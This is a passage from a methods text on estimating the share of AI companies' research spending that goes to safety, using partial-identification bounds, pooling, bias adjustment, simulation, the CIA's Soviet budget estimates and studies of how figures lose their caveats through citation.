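
### Unclassified staff

Suppose an analyst has a company's complete staff list. Job titles and publications show that 4% of the staff do safety work and 80% don't. The other 16% have profiles that reveal nothing about their work. If none of them does safety work, the share is 4%, and if all of them do, it is 20%. If u is the fraction of unclassified staff who do safety work, then:

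safety share = 4% + 16% × u, with u between 0 and 1

Without assumptions about u, the width of the range always equals the unclassified share, here 16 percentage points.

If the percentages came from a random sample of 500 employees, the 90% margin of error would be about 1.4 points for the 4% and 2.9 points for the 20%. Sampling more people would shrink those margins, but the 16-point gap would remain as long as the same proportion had uninformative profiles. Manski therefore treats sampling error and identification as separate problems. The gap is an identification problem, so narrowing it requires better data, such as an internal list of teams.

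Researchers often ignore the missing cases. The analyst could classify 84% of staff, and those identified as doing safety work make up 4% of all staff, so ignoring the rest gives a safety share of 4/84, or 4.8%. This is correct only if the unclassified staff are as likely to do safety work as the classified staff. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and Manski considers it rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments. It is doubtful here too, because people on mixed-purpose projects are probably harder to classify than salespeople.

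Weaker assumptions narrow the range without reducing it to a point:

| Assumption about the unclassified 16% | Safety share of all staff | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% to 20% | 16 points |
| At most half do safety work | 4% to 12% | 8 points |
| Also, they are at least as likely to do it as classified staff | 4.8% to 12% | 7.2 points |
| They are exactly as likely to do it as classified staff | 4.8% | 0 |

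The assumption that at most half of unclassified staff do safety work is the most useful and fairly easy to defend. Among classified staff, other employees outnumber safety staff by 20 to 1, and the assumption requires only that safety staff are not a majority of the unclassified group. It could still fail, for example if the company told its safety researchers to keep their work off public profiles. The assumption that unclassified staff are at least as likely as classified staff to do safety work also seems reasonable, but it raises the lower bound by less than a percentage point.

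Manski calls the tradeoff in this table the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion.

### Evidence that gives only a floor or a ceiling

Many sources too weak for a point estimate can still give an upper or lower bound. Anthropic's 6% figure leaves out mixed-purpose work, so it is a floor for any definition that includes some of that work. This holds only if the company classified its projects correctly. If a sixth of the compute it counted as safety research went to capability projects, the floor would be 5%.

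When in doubt, Westover and Sheffield deliberately count work as capabilities. The remaining compute can still include narrow product development, which an analyst would have to subtract before using the remainder as a floor for safety. Their approach also sets almost no ceiling on safety's share. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, safety's share of research compute is at least 6% if all the non-capabilities research is safety research, but the other 94% could contain any amount of mixed-purpose work done mainly for safety. In their example of the same company after a cap, capabilities research falls to 19% of all compute and non-capabilities research rises to 11%. The floor rises to 37%, but the possible range is still 63 points wide.

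A staff list gives a ceiling only if nobody outside the list does safety work. Suppose the invented company lists 100 safety researchers, and 60 other employees each spend a quarter of their time on safety. The true total is 115 full-time equivalents, 15 more than the list shows. McAleese's count of dedicated research teams is better treated as a floor, provided the people he counted work mainly on safety. Olson's count may include policy and trust-and-safety staff, so it could be a ceiling for safety research, but only if few people do that research part-time.

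Testimony often covers only one team, so it can set a floor on a company's safety investment but not a ceiling. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. That sets a ceiling on the team's compute, but not on OpenAI's total safety compute, because other groups also worked on safety. The 1–2% reported for the team is a floor for the whole company, if the figure is accurate and it is clear what it is a percentage of. Safety's share of a company's publications gives neither a floor nor a ceiling, because unpublished capability research makes it too high and safety posts missing from the count make it too low.

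### Bounding Anthropic's share

The formula s = w·h + (1 − w)·c needs a range for each input: staff's share of research cost (w), safety's share of staff cost (h) and safety's share of compute cost (c).

The accounts alone only narrow w to between about 8% and 82%. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, and EconoTimes puts all of its compute and infrastructure spending at $8.945 billion. If all of that compute and infrastructure was for research, the remaining $0.8 billion or so of research spending went on other things, which puts w at 8%. Everything except compute cost about $8.0 billion, and if all of that was research, w is 82%.

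Quarterly figures help lower this ceiling. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, and it spent 48 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, or about $5.6 billion. Subtracting these figures from the half-year totals leaves $4.7 billion in revenue and $3.4 billion in compute spending for the first quarter. Between the two quarters, revenue rose by $6.9 billion and compute spending by $2.2 billion.

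If research compute cost at least as much in the second quarter as in the first, and serving customers took the same amount of compute per dollar of revenue in both, then serving can account for at most the whole $2.2 billion increase, or 32 cents per extra dollar of revenue. Serving then cost at most $5.2 billion over the half-year, which leaves at least $3.8 billion for research compute and makes w at most 61%. The assumption about serving is the weaker one, because Anthropic may have become more efficient between the quarters, and the ceiling on w could then be higher.

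The same reasoning gives a lower ceiling for 2025. Epoch AI put training compute at $4.1 billion that year and all costs except compute at $2.9 billion, so w was at most 41%. The worked example keeps the 61% ceiling for 2026 because other costs have since grown faster than compute. It also assumes that serving customers took at least a fifth of all compute, which puts the floor for w at 27%.

The range for h comes from two staff counts. The 40 researchers McAleese counted in 2025 would be 5.3% of the research staff if half of Anthropic's 1,500 employees in March 2026 worked in research. The share was probably higher in 2025. If it hasn't fallen below 5% since then, 5% is a reasonable floor.

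The ceiling is based on the roughly 170 people left for Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Olson's count. McAleese found 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, so at most 140 of the 170 were at Anthropic, or 19% of 750 research staff. Rounding up to 20% allows for only about 10 full-time equivalents of part-time safety work. The ceiling also depends on the assumptions that Olson's total includes Mentat's figure of 200 for OpenAI and that half of Anthropic's employees work in research. If only a third did, 140 people would be 28% of the research staff.

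The lower bound for c is 6%. The upper bound of 12% assumes that mixed-purpose work done mainly for safety used no more compute than purely safety research. IT之家 and EconoTimes also report a 12% figure from Anthropic's disclosure, but it measures something else, so it doesn't support this upper bound.

### Checking the corners

When two of the inputs stay fixed, s changes in a straight line as the third one moves. It therefore can't reach a peak or a low point in the middle of a range. The highest and lowest values must be at corners, where every input is at one end of its range. Three inputs have eight corners:

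| h | c | s if w = 27% | s if w = 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 12% | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 6% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 12% | 14.2% | 16.9% |

Safety's share of research spending is between 5.4% and 16.9%, and both extremes occur when w is 61%. A higher w gives more weight to h and less to c, which lowers s when h is smaller than c (top row) and raises it when h is larger (bottom row). An analyst who put the lowest value of each input into the formula would get 5.7% instead of the true minimum of 5.4%. The error is small here because the lowest values of h and c, 5% and 6%, are close together. If c were known to be 12%, the same shortcut would give 10.1% instead of 7.7%.

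Uncertainty about h widens the range for s the most. When w is 61%, raising h from 5% to 20% adds 9.2 points to s, while raising c from 6% to 12% adds 2.3. If w were only 27%, the two changes would add about the same amount. Knowing that h was exactly 10% would narrow the range for s to between 7.1% and 11.5%, while knowing that c was exactly 6% would leave it between 5.4% and 14.5%.

The result is less sensitive to w. If w at Anthropic were between 20% and 30%, close to the values for MiniMax and Z.ai, s would be between 5.7% and 14.4%.

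So far, each input could take any value in its range regardless of the others. An assumption that links them can rule out some combinations. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. If safety's share of compute was therefore no larger than its share of staff cost, h is at least as large as c. Since s is an average of the two, it can't be lower than c. The floor then becomes 6%, regardless of w or McAleese's count.

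The link between h and c may not hold because the worked example counts training data and other purchases as staff costs. Parekh reports that Anthropic had an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the half-year, against an operating loss of $693 million. Companies usually leave stock pay out of adjusted figures. If stock pay makes up most of the $2.3 billion difference between the two figures, it explains only part of the $8.0 billion of non-compute spending. Much of the rest may have gone to data for training more capable models, which would lower h.

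The table adds the assumptions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones:

| Assumption added | Range for s |
|---|---|
| Only the accounts and the 6% disclosure | 1% to 100% |
| Staff counts put h between 5% and 20% | 5.2% to 93% |
| Mixed-purpose safety compute was no larger than purely safety compute | 5.2% to 18.6% |
| w was between 27% and 61% | 5.4% to 16.9% |
| Safety's share of compute was no larger than its share of staff cost | 6.0% to 16.9% |

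The answer to the worked question is therefore about 6% to 17% of research and development spending, or roughly $580 million to $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026. The earlier estimate of 7.8% is near the bottom of that range because it used the lowest possible value for c.

The limit on mixed-purpose compute narrows the range far more than any other assumption, but no published figure supports it. Its exact value matters less than having a limit at all. Even if mixed-purpose safety work used twice as much compute as pure safety research, letting c reach 18%, the ceiling for s would rise only to 19.2%.

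### Ranges that do not overlap

Ranges for the same quantity can be combined by keeping only the values that lie in all of them. Manski gives an example with three clinicians, here called A, B and C. The data put patients' chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7 for A, between 0.2 and 0.6 for B, and between 0.5 and 1 for C. If all three groups of patients have the same chance of survival, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. A's range is the narrowest, but it doesn't affect the result. A source with a very wide range can still be useful if its lower limit is high enough or its upper limit is low enough.

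A narrow overlap can mean that the sources almost contradict each other, so it isn't always reassuring. If B's range had ended at 0.45, no value would have fit all three, and at least one assumption or measurement would have been wrong.

Suppose two analysts estimate safety's share of research pay at the invented company. One uses a leaked budget and gets 4% to 7%. The other uses a staff list, assumes equal pay and gets 9% to 13%. They should check the possible causes in this order:

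1. Definition and date. If the staff list includes security engineers who make up 4% of research staff, removing them changes the higher range to 5% to 9%, which overlaps with the budget. Alternatively, the list might be a year old. If research staff have doubled since then while safety staff stayed the same, 9% to 13% becomes 4.5% to 6.5%.
2. Assumptions, starting with those that have the least support. Here that is equal pay.
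3. Sources. The budget may be a draft, or the list may contain duplicates.

The analysts check definitions and dates first because they can often do so without deciding whose evidence is better. If they began by doubting the sources, they might reject whichever result they disliked.

Analysts shouldn't just widen both ranges until they meet. Adding a percentage point to each end would make the ranges meet at 8%, which both originally excluded. It would also hide the mistake that caused the conflict.

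A different approach is to relax one named assumption by a stated amount. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) gives an example that starts by assuming two groups have exactly the same probability of an outcome. No value fits the data under that assumption, so the assumption is false. The method then allows the probabilities to differ slightly and increases the tolerance until some values fit, which happens at 0.1. Increasing the tolerance further widens the set of values that fit, until it reaches the range that holds without the assumption.

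The two analysts could do the same with the assumption of equal pay. Their ranges meet if the company's other researchers earn at least 31% more than its safety researchers. Readers can then judge whether that gap is plausible and know what evidence to look for. If none of the checks resolves the conflict, the analysts should publish both ranges and state that they conflict. The counts for OpenAI, at most 40 people on one reading and about 200 on the other, may have to stay unreconciled until someone publishes a list.

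### When bounds are too wide

Some statisticians doubt that honest bounds are very useful. In 1954, William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested calculating the largest likely error in a survey when nothing is known about the people who didn't answer. Cochran later decided that the results were too large to be useful. The same complaint applies to the bounds for Anthropic, because without a limit on mixed-purpose compute, safety's share could be anywhere from 5.2% to 93%.

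Manski replies that a stronger assumption makes the answer narrower but less credible. If well-supported assumptions give a wide range, researchers should accept a weaker conclusion than they would like. People who disagree about stronger assumptions can still accept a result that relies only on weak ones. Manski (2025) adds in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that better data can ease the tradeoff but not eliminate it.

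He also criticizes researchers who avoid a wide range by switching to a question they can answer precisely. He quotes Tukey, who preferred "an approximate answer to the right question" to an exact answer to the wrong one. For Anthropic, the tempting substitute is the 6% figure, which is fairly precise but covers only compute for purely safety research in one week. The question in this example is about spending on all work whose main purpose is safety.

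The Law of Decreasing Credibility doesn't measure how much each assumption reduces credibility, so it can't show whether the limit on mixed-purpose compute is reasonable. Publishing the range after each added assumption lets readers stop at the last assumption they accept. Someone who rejects the compute limit can still use the lower bound of 5.2%.

Whether a range is too wide also depends on the decision. A range of 6% to 17% is enough to reject a claim that safety took a quarter of Anthropic's research spending, but not to settle whether it took more than a tenth. For decisions that depend on where the true value lies within the range, Manski favors a rule called minimax regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have, and the rule picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

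Suppose a regulator wants safety to reach 20% of Anthropic's research spending and must decide now how large an increase to require. The increase needed is between 3 and 14 percentage points. If each point too many does as much harm as each point too few, the rule gives 8.5 points, which is off by at most 5.5. If each point too few does twice as much harm, the rule gives about 10.3 points.

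## Combining estimates and reporting the uncertainty

Bounds show which values are possible but not which are likely. An analyst with several estimates may be able to say more by combining them, but only if they measure the same quantity.

Suppose safety accounts for 3% of a company's employees, 6% of its research compute and 20% of its publications. The average of these figures is 9.7%, and their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 7.1%. Neither result is safety's share of anything at the company, so better data could not confirm or refute either one.

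Estimates are fit to combine when they share a definition, base, unit and date but have different origins. Their ranges should also overlap. In the earlier example, two analysts gave ranges of 4% to 7% and 9% to 13%. Averaging the midpoints gives 8.25%, which is outside both ranges.

### Choosing one estimate, reporting the span or pooling

When estimates are comparable, the simplest approach is to use the one with the best methods and ignore the rest. Readers can then trace the result to a single source, and poor estimates don't distort it. But someone has to decide which estimate is best, and they can easily favor the one that gives the answer they want.

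Reporting the range from the lowest estimate to the highest avoids that decision. This suits a few estimates that nobody can rank, but the worst estimates set the ends of the range, so new estimates can widen it but never narrow it.

Pooling, or taking a weighted average, uses all the evidence and gives better estimates more influence. It reduces errors that point in different directions, but if every estimate is too low, the average will be too low as well.

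A British medical decision shows how much the choice can matter. The National Institute for Clinical Excellence was considering routine injections for pregnant women with Rhesus negative blood, to stop them from producing antibodies that could harm a later baby. It relied mainly on the two most relevant studies, which together put the odds of producing antibodies at 0.37 times the odds without the injections. Pooling eight studies gave 0.28. Both results favored the injections, so the method affected the estimated size of the benefit but not the decision.

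### Pooling on a logarithmic scale

Errors in estimates of safety investment tend to be multiplicative. An analyst who misjudges mixed-purpose work may be off by a factor of two, whether the true share is 3% or 12%. An estimate of 6% would be off by that factor in both cases, although it is 3 percentage points from one and 6 from the other. The geometric mean treats these two errors as equal because it averages the logarithms of the estimates and then converts the result back.

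The usual weights are one divided by the square of each estimate's uncertainty, σ, measured on the logarithmic scale:

log of pooled estimate = sum of (log of estimate ÷ σ²) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ σ²)

Suppose one estimate of safety's share at the invented company is 6%, with a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of the true figure. Another is 12%, with a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2. Errors of this size would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time, so the estimates don't conflict. The first estimate is more precise and gets about three-quarters of the weight. The pooled share is 7.2%, with a two-thirds chance of lying between 5.0% and 10.2%. A plain average would be 9%.

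The method can't handle an estimate of zero, which has no logarithm. It also works badly for shares near 100%, because the range it produces can extend above 100%.

### Adjusting for judged bias

The weights in that example assume that each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But Anthropic's 6% figure is probably too low, and giving it less weight would not fix this because it would still pull the average down.

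Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, developed a method for this problem using the eight Rhesus studies. They first defined a target question and described an ideal version of each study. They classed differences between the actual study and its ideal version as internal biases, such as comparing women treated in different years. They classed differences between the ideal version and the target question as external biases, such as a different dose. Four assessors, who were the paper's authors, then judged the size of each bias.

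For each possible bias in a study, an assessor marked a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. Turner and colleagues chose this 67% range because people tend to judge moderate levels of certainty better than high ones. The middle of the range shifts the study's estimate, and its width adds to the study's uncertainty. After adjustment, the pooled odds ratio moved only from 0.28 to 0.25, but its variance almost tripled. The largest study lost the most precision, because its original variance reflected only a small random error and left out the uncertainty about bias from its design.

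The same method can be applied to Anthropic's 6%. The judgments below are invented to illustrate it:

| Possible bias | True share divided by reported share, 67% range |
|---|---|
| Anthropic misclassified some projects | 0.9 to 1.11 |
| It left out mixed-purpose work done mainly for safety | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| The week in July was not typical | 0.8 to 1.25 |

Combining these on the logarithmic scale raises the estimate to 8.4% of research compute, with a 67% range of 6% to 12% and a 90% range of about 5% to 15%. The 67% range happens to match the limits that the worked example uses for c, safety's share of compute cost, so an assessor with these judgments would see a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside those limits.

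A simpler alternative is to weight estimates by type of evidence. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme that gives randomized trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. Such weights are quick to assign and hard to manipulate, but they ignore the direction of bias, which is often the best-known fact about an estimate of safety investment.

Turner and colleagues took medians across their four assessors to represent a typical opinion, but they recommend presenting separate results when assessors' opinions diverge. In their example, the four assessors' odds ratios ranged only from 0.25 to 0.31. They also warn that biases are probably similar across studies. Their calculation ignores this, so even the tripled variance is likely to be too small.

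### Triangulation

Researchers who study the causes of disease often have evidence that is too varied to pool. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as integrating results from several approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. Researchers who triangulate assume that each approach may be biased and check whether those biases could explain the results, whereas pooling assumes that each study estimates the same effect without bias.

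Their criteria require the analyst to use at least two approaches to the same question and to state each one's main biases and the timing of what it measures. Where possible, the analyst should also state the direction of each bias, and ideally include approaches biased in opposite directions. If a method that tends to give low answers finds 8% and one that tends to give high answers finds 9%, the truth is probably close to both. If both methods tend to give low answers, their agreement supports little more than a lower bound.

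The range of 5% to 20% for h, safety's share of staff cost, is a rough example. The low end comes from McAleese's count, which is probably too low, and the high end from Olson's, which is probably too high for research. The range is wide, but two counts that probably err in opposite directions are more informative here than another count of dedicated research teams would be.

According to Lawlor and colleagues, running several calculations on the same data doesn't count as triangulation, because any flaws in the data affect every calculation. *Triangulation in biomedical research* adds that different methods may agree because they share a bias, for example if they all use a data source that misclassifies outcomes.

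*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly prospective, meaning that researchers choose complementary approaches before they start. Outsiders usually have to accept whatever evidence companies and journalists publish, but they can still choose what to collect next. A new estimate of the share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety would help most if it came from a source that tends to err differently from the existing ones.

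### Simulating the worked question

The three inputs to the worked question can't be averaged, because they measure different things. The formula s = w·h + (1 − w)·c combines them instead, where w is staff's share of research cost. A simulation draws a random value for each input, calculates s, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results depend on how likely each value is to be drawn:

| Input | Limits | Assumed distribution |
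|---|---|---|
| w | 27% to 61% | Every value equally likely |
| h | 5% to 20% | Flat on a logarithmic scale, so half the draws are below 10% |
| c | 6% to 12% | Every value equally likely |

The draws are independent, so a high value of h doesn't make a high value of c more likely. Under these assumptions, the median of s is 9.6%, and 90% of the results lie between 6.6% and 13.7%. In dollars, the median is about $930 million for the first half of 2026, and the interval runs from about $640 million to $1.3 billion.

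The interval is much narrower than the bounds of 5.4% to 16.9%, although both use the same limits. The upper bound requires all three inputs to be at their highest values at once, which almost never happens when the draws are independent.

About 43% of the results are above 10%, but this share depends on the assumption that every value of c between 6% and 12% is equally likely. No evidence shows that they are, so the 43% is not a reliable estimate of the probability that safety took more than a tenth of Anthropic's research spending.

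### How assumed distributions create false precision

The table repeats the simulation with one assumption changed at a time:

| Change | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.6% to 13.7% |
| Values near the middle of each range are likelier (triangular distributions) | 9.5% | 7.4% to 12.3% |
| h and c always rise and fall together | 9.4% | 5.9% to 14.7% |
| Draws in which c exceeds h are discarded | 10.8% | 7.2% to 14.2% |
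| c can be as high as 18% | 11.4% | 7.1% to 16.2% |

Assuming that middle values are more likely narrows the interval by almost a third, from 7.1 percentage points to 4.9. Many analysts would make this assumption because extreme values seem implausible, and they may be right. But the limits and the data are unchanged, so the narrowing comes only from that hunch.

Assuming independence can narrow an interval even more. Suppose Anthropic has ten mixed-purpose projects of equal size, and the analyst has no idea what fraction of each one's compute counts as safety. If the analyst draws one fraction for all ten, the 90% interval for the total runs from 5% to 95% of their compute. Drawing a separate fraction for each project shrinks it to about 35% to 65%, because high and low draws cancel out, even though the analyst still knows nothing about any of the projects. If one company-wide rule determines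 how all ten are classified, the errors won't cancel out and the wide interval is the right one.

The last change in the table, which loosens the unsupported limit on mixed-purpose compute, affects the median most. An analyst should therefore publish the bounds next to the simulated interval and show how the interval changes when the least certain assumption is varied.

### The CIA's estimates of Soviet military spending

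During the Cold War, the CIA estimated the Soviet Union's secret military budget. Its analysts listed the physical parts of the military, such as weapons and personnel, and worked out what they cost. They made one estimate in dollars, to compare the size of the Soviet and American efforts, and one in rubles, to find the burden on the Soviet economy. For some items, they converted dollars to rubles using ratios that reflected how efficiently each country produced those items.

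In May 1976 the CIA published a major revision of the ruble estimates. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, gives the figures before and after:

| Estimate | A year earlier | May 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970, in 1970 rubles | 29 billion | 40 to 50 billion |
| Spending in 1975, in 1970 rubles | 34 billion | 55 to 60 billion |
| Annual growth | 3% | 4% to 5% |
| Share of gross national product | Less than 8% | 11% to 13% |

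About 90% of the increase in the CIA's estimate came from a better understanding of ruble prices and costs, not from the discovery of a much larger army, and the dollar estimates hardly changed. The Soviet Union was spending a much larger share of its economy than the CIA had thought to get the same military forces.

Earlier CIA studies had put the Soviet defense burden at 6% to 8% of gross national product, which doesn't overlap with the revised range of 11% to 13%. The earlier range may have covered differences between studies, but an error in the price conversion would move all of them in the same direction. The revised range has a similar limitation. Its low end uses a narrow American definition of defense and its high end uses a broader Soviet one, so its width reflects the choice of definition, not the chance that the prices were still wrong. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending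 in Rubles* (1977) at least made this clear by reporting a separate range for each definition.

Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's director of net assessment, had already given a wider range in a September 1975 letter, writing that 10% to 20% was more likely than 6% to 8% (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1975). He suspected that Soviet military production was less efficient than the CIA assumed, which would make the CIA's dollar-ruble ratios too low. He also listed costs that the estimates didn't fully represent, including support from civilian ministries and building factories in remote places for security. He added that the dollar and ruble estimates used the same list of forces and some of the same conversion factors, so an error in these could affect both.

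Marshall's range contained the later figure of 11% to 13%, but it was five times as wide as the CIA's, and the later figure was itself an estimate. The stronger evidence in his favor is that he identified the conversion as a weak point before the revision.

The method of judged bias gives a mixed result in this case. Starting from 7%, the middle of the old range, an analyst who gave the ruble prices a two-thirds chance of being right to within a factor of 1.5 would get a 90% range of 3.6% to 13.6%, which includes the revised figure. With a factor of 1.25, the range would be 4.8% to 10.1%, which doesn't include it. Using the method leads the analyst to question the prices, but it doesn't provide the right factor. Outsiders who estimate safety spending have the same difficulty with mixed-purpose work, even if they count staff and chips accurately.

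The revised estimates later went wrong too. According to Noren, the CIA kept reporting defense growth of 4% to 5% a year until it announced in 1983 that weapons procurement had been flat since 1976. The 1976 revision also damaged confidence in the defense estimates at the Pentagon and among senators, just as better intelligence was improving the underlying count of Soviet forces. On Soviet economic growth, The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* says the agency was "pursuing false precision" when it tried to distinguish 2.0% from 2.5%.

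### A form for reporting the result

An estimate is easier to check and correct if its definition and assumptions appear in the same place as its range. For the worked question, a completed form could look like this:

| Entry | Answer |
|---|---|
| Definition | Research whose main purpose is safety, including safeguards research but not security, policy, or trust and safety |
| Base | Anthropic's research and development expense of $9.74 billion, including stock pay |
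| Date | January to June 2026, with a compute share from July 13 to 20 |
| Range | 5.4% to 16.9% if the limits on the inputs hold; simulated median 9.6%, 90% interval 6.6% to 13.7% |
| Main assumption | Mixed-purpose compute used mainly for safety was no larger than purely safety compute |
| Confidence in the sources | Fairly high for the accounts, moderate for the compute share, low for the staff share |
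| What would change the answer | A count of Anthropic's research and safety staff, its mixed-purpose compute, or a safety figure in its accounts |

The confidence entry is separate from the range because the width of a range is not a reliable guide to the quality of its sources. The CIA's estimate of 6% to 8% might have looked less secure with a note beside it reporting low confidence in the ruble prices.

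A one-sentence version of the form might read: "Safety accounted for about 10% (between 5% and 17%) of Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026, assuming that mixed-purpose work added no more to the safety total than purely safety research did." The assumption should stay in the sentence because it is the part a skeptical reader would most want to dispute.

### Whether ranges cost readers' trust

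Analysts may worry that admitting so much uncertainty will make readers dismiss the estimate. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others saw a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 without any uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

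Across the four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the numbers slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for verbal statements. They had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the numbers. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same pattern in a larger study of COVID-19 statistics, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, which surveyed 10,519 people.

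Adding the word "estimated" to a figure didn't make people see it as more uncertain, so analysts can't rely on that word to convey uncertainty. In the third experiment, readers trusted a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000 about as much when it came with a range of 17,000 to 215,000 as when it came alone. They trusted it less when the range appeared without the central figure or was written as plus or minus 99,000. These results favor giving the median along with the range, even when the range is very wide.

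The results also held for migration, on which British opinion is divided. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the range the same way as everyone else. In the BBC experiment, readers who saw unemployment of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% noticed the uncertainty but did not trust the figure or the statisticians any less.

These were mostly official statistics, and an outsider's estimate of a company's spending might be received less well. The second experiment also gives a reason to explain the range as well as state it. Halving or doubling the range's width made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was, possibly because they couldn't tell whether a range was wide for that kind of figure. A report may need to tell readers that the upper end of the Anthropic estimate is about three times the lower end.

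## How figures lose their caveats when they are repeated

Most readers of an estimate meet it secondhand, in the words of someone who had room for one number. Suppose a columnist writes about the invented company with 5,000 employees and 1,000 researchers: "A rough count in March found that about 10% of its researchers work on safety." Anyone who repeats that sentence can damage it in several ways:

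| Change | Repeated version | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base dropped | "10% of the company works on safety" | Safety researchers are 2% of employees |
| Date dropped | The same 10%, a year later | If the research staff has doubled and the safety staff hasn't grown, the share is now 5% |
| Scope widened | "10% of AI researchers work on safety" | The count covered one company |
| Hedge dropped | "A count found that 10% work on safety" | Readers no longer know that the count was rough |
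| Quantity swapped | "10% of its research budget goes to safety" | The columnist counted people, not money |
| Copy cited as origin | "10%, according to a news site" | Readers who follow the citation find no method |

The last change doesn't affect the number or its meaning, but it hides the other changes, because a reader who can't find the original can't tell what has changed since.

### Greenberg's map of a medical claim

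In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced changes like these through a whole medical literature. He chose one claim about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis, which holds that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibers and injures them. He searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, for every English-language paper that addressed the claim and found 242. He recorded the 675 citations those papers gave for their statements about it and classified each as supportive, neutral or critical.

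Ten of the papers had data directly relevant to the claim. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported it, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

The claim spread mostly through review articles. Greenberg measured this with citation paths, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to another. If A cites B and B cites C, the paths are A to B, B to C, and A to C. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. About 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by one research group, and those reviews contained no new data on the claim. Greenberg calls this amplification. Someone who saw the claim in dozens of papers could reasonably suppose that dozens of teams had confirmed it.

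He also named several ways a citation can misrepresent its source. In citation diversion, the citing paper changes what the source found. One study had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibers in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as support. In citation transmutation, a hypothesis is restated as fact without new evidence. One paper had suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes", and a later one cited it for the unqualified claim that they come first. A dead end citation leads to a paper that doesn't address the point. Of the 37 citations for the idea that the protein builds up before other damage appears, nine were dead ends.

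Greenberg tested how much the neglect of critical papers mattered by simulating a network in which every supportive statement also cited the contrary evidence then available. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities, meaning papers that are central in the citation network. He did no experiments on the disease, so his study is evidence that belief in the claim was stronger than the data justified, not that the claim is false. The classification also depends on how a person reads each sentence, although a second researcher checked 17% of the papers.

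*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to two percentages, which makes it a closer parallel to figures about safety spending. Thousands of documents repeat that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. Puy and colleagues collected 3,693 documents and found that only about 1.5% of the documents cited for either number had original data. About 80% of the citation paths for the 40% figure, and 60% for the 70% figure, ended in a document that had no data or didn't contain the number.

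The earliest source with data for the 40% figure was a forecast that irrigation would have to supply 40% of grain in 2000, and it didn't cover other crops. Only one document cites it, so the number probably spread from somewhere else. Some authors also confused water withdrawn with water consumed. Much of the water farms withdraw flows back to rivers and aquifers, but consumed water does not, so the 70% figure has very different implications for people downstream depending on which it refers to.

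A hedge or a range became a plain fact on 9% of the paths, but on about 8% a later author added a hedge that the source didn't have. A badly sourced number can still be roughly right. When Puy and colleagues recalculated both shares from the available data, 95% of the results lay between 70% and 85% for water and between 23% and 44% for wheat and maize. Both familiar numbers fall within those ranges, though each is near one end.

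*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar pattern in research on surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. In a network built from 51 follow-up studies and the studies they cited, an article questioning whether the operation works received only two citations. But researchers tend to choose claims they already doubt when they study citation, so none of these studies shows how often it goes wrong in general.

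Tracing figures about AI safety rarely requires computer analysis, because news stories and web pages usually name one source each and the chains of citation are short enough to read by hand. Greenberg's practice of comparing each statement with what its source contains still applies.

### From four companies to every safety researcher

Olson's count of 373 staff covered four companies, but it is best known through the column's first sentence, where Olson writes that the people working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". That sentence is free to read, while the count is behind Bloomberg's paywall. This alone may explain why people repeat the image more readily than the number.

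| Detail | Olson's free opening | Mentat | Intelligibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| People counted | Behind the paywall | About 373 | Missing |
| Base | Behind the paywall | More than 11,000 employees | Missing |
| Scope | "These companies", unnamed | Four named companies | The whole AI industry |
| Type of work | "Safety-oriented roles" | Full-time safety work, with a warning that nobody has defined it | Preventing catastrophic harm |
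| Hedge | "Appears", "might", "rough estimate" | Warning that the method is undisclosed | None; everyone would fit "easily" |
| Author | Named | Named | Named |
| Date | March 18, 2026 | Missing | March 18 |

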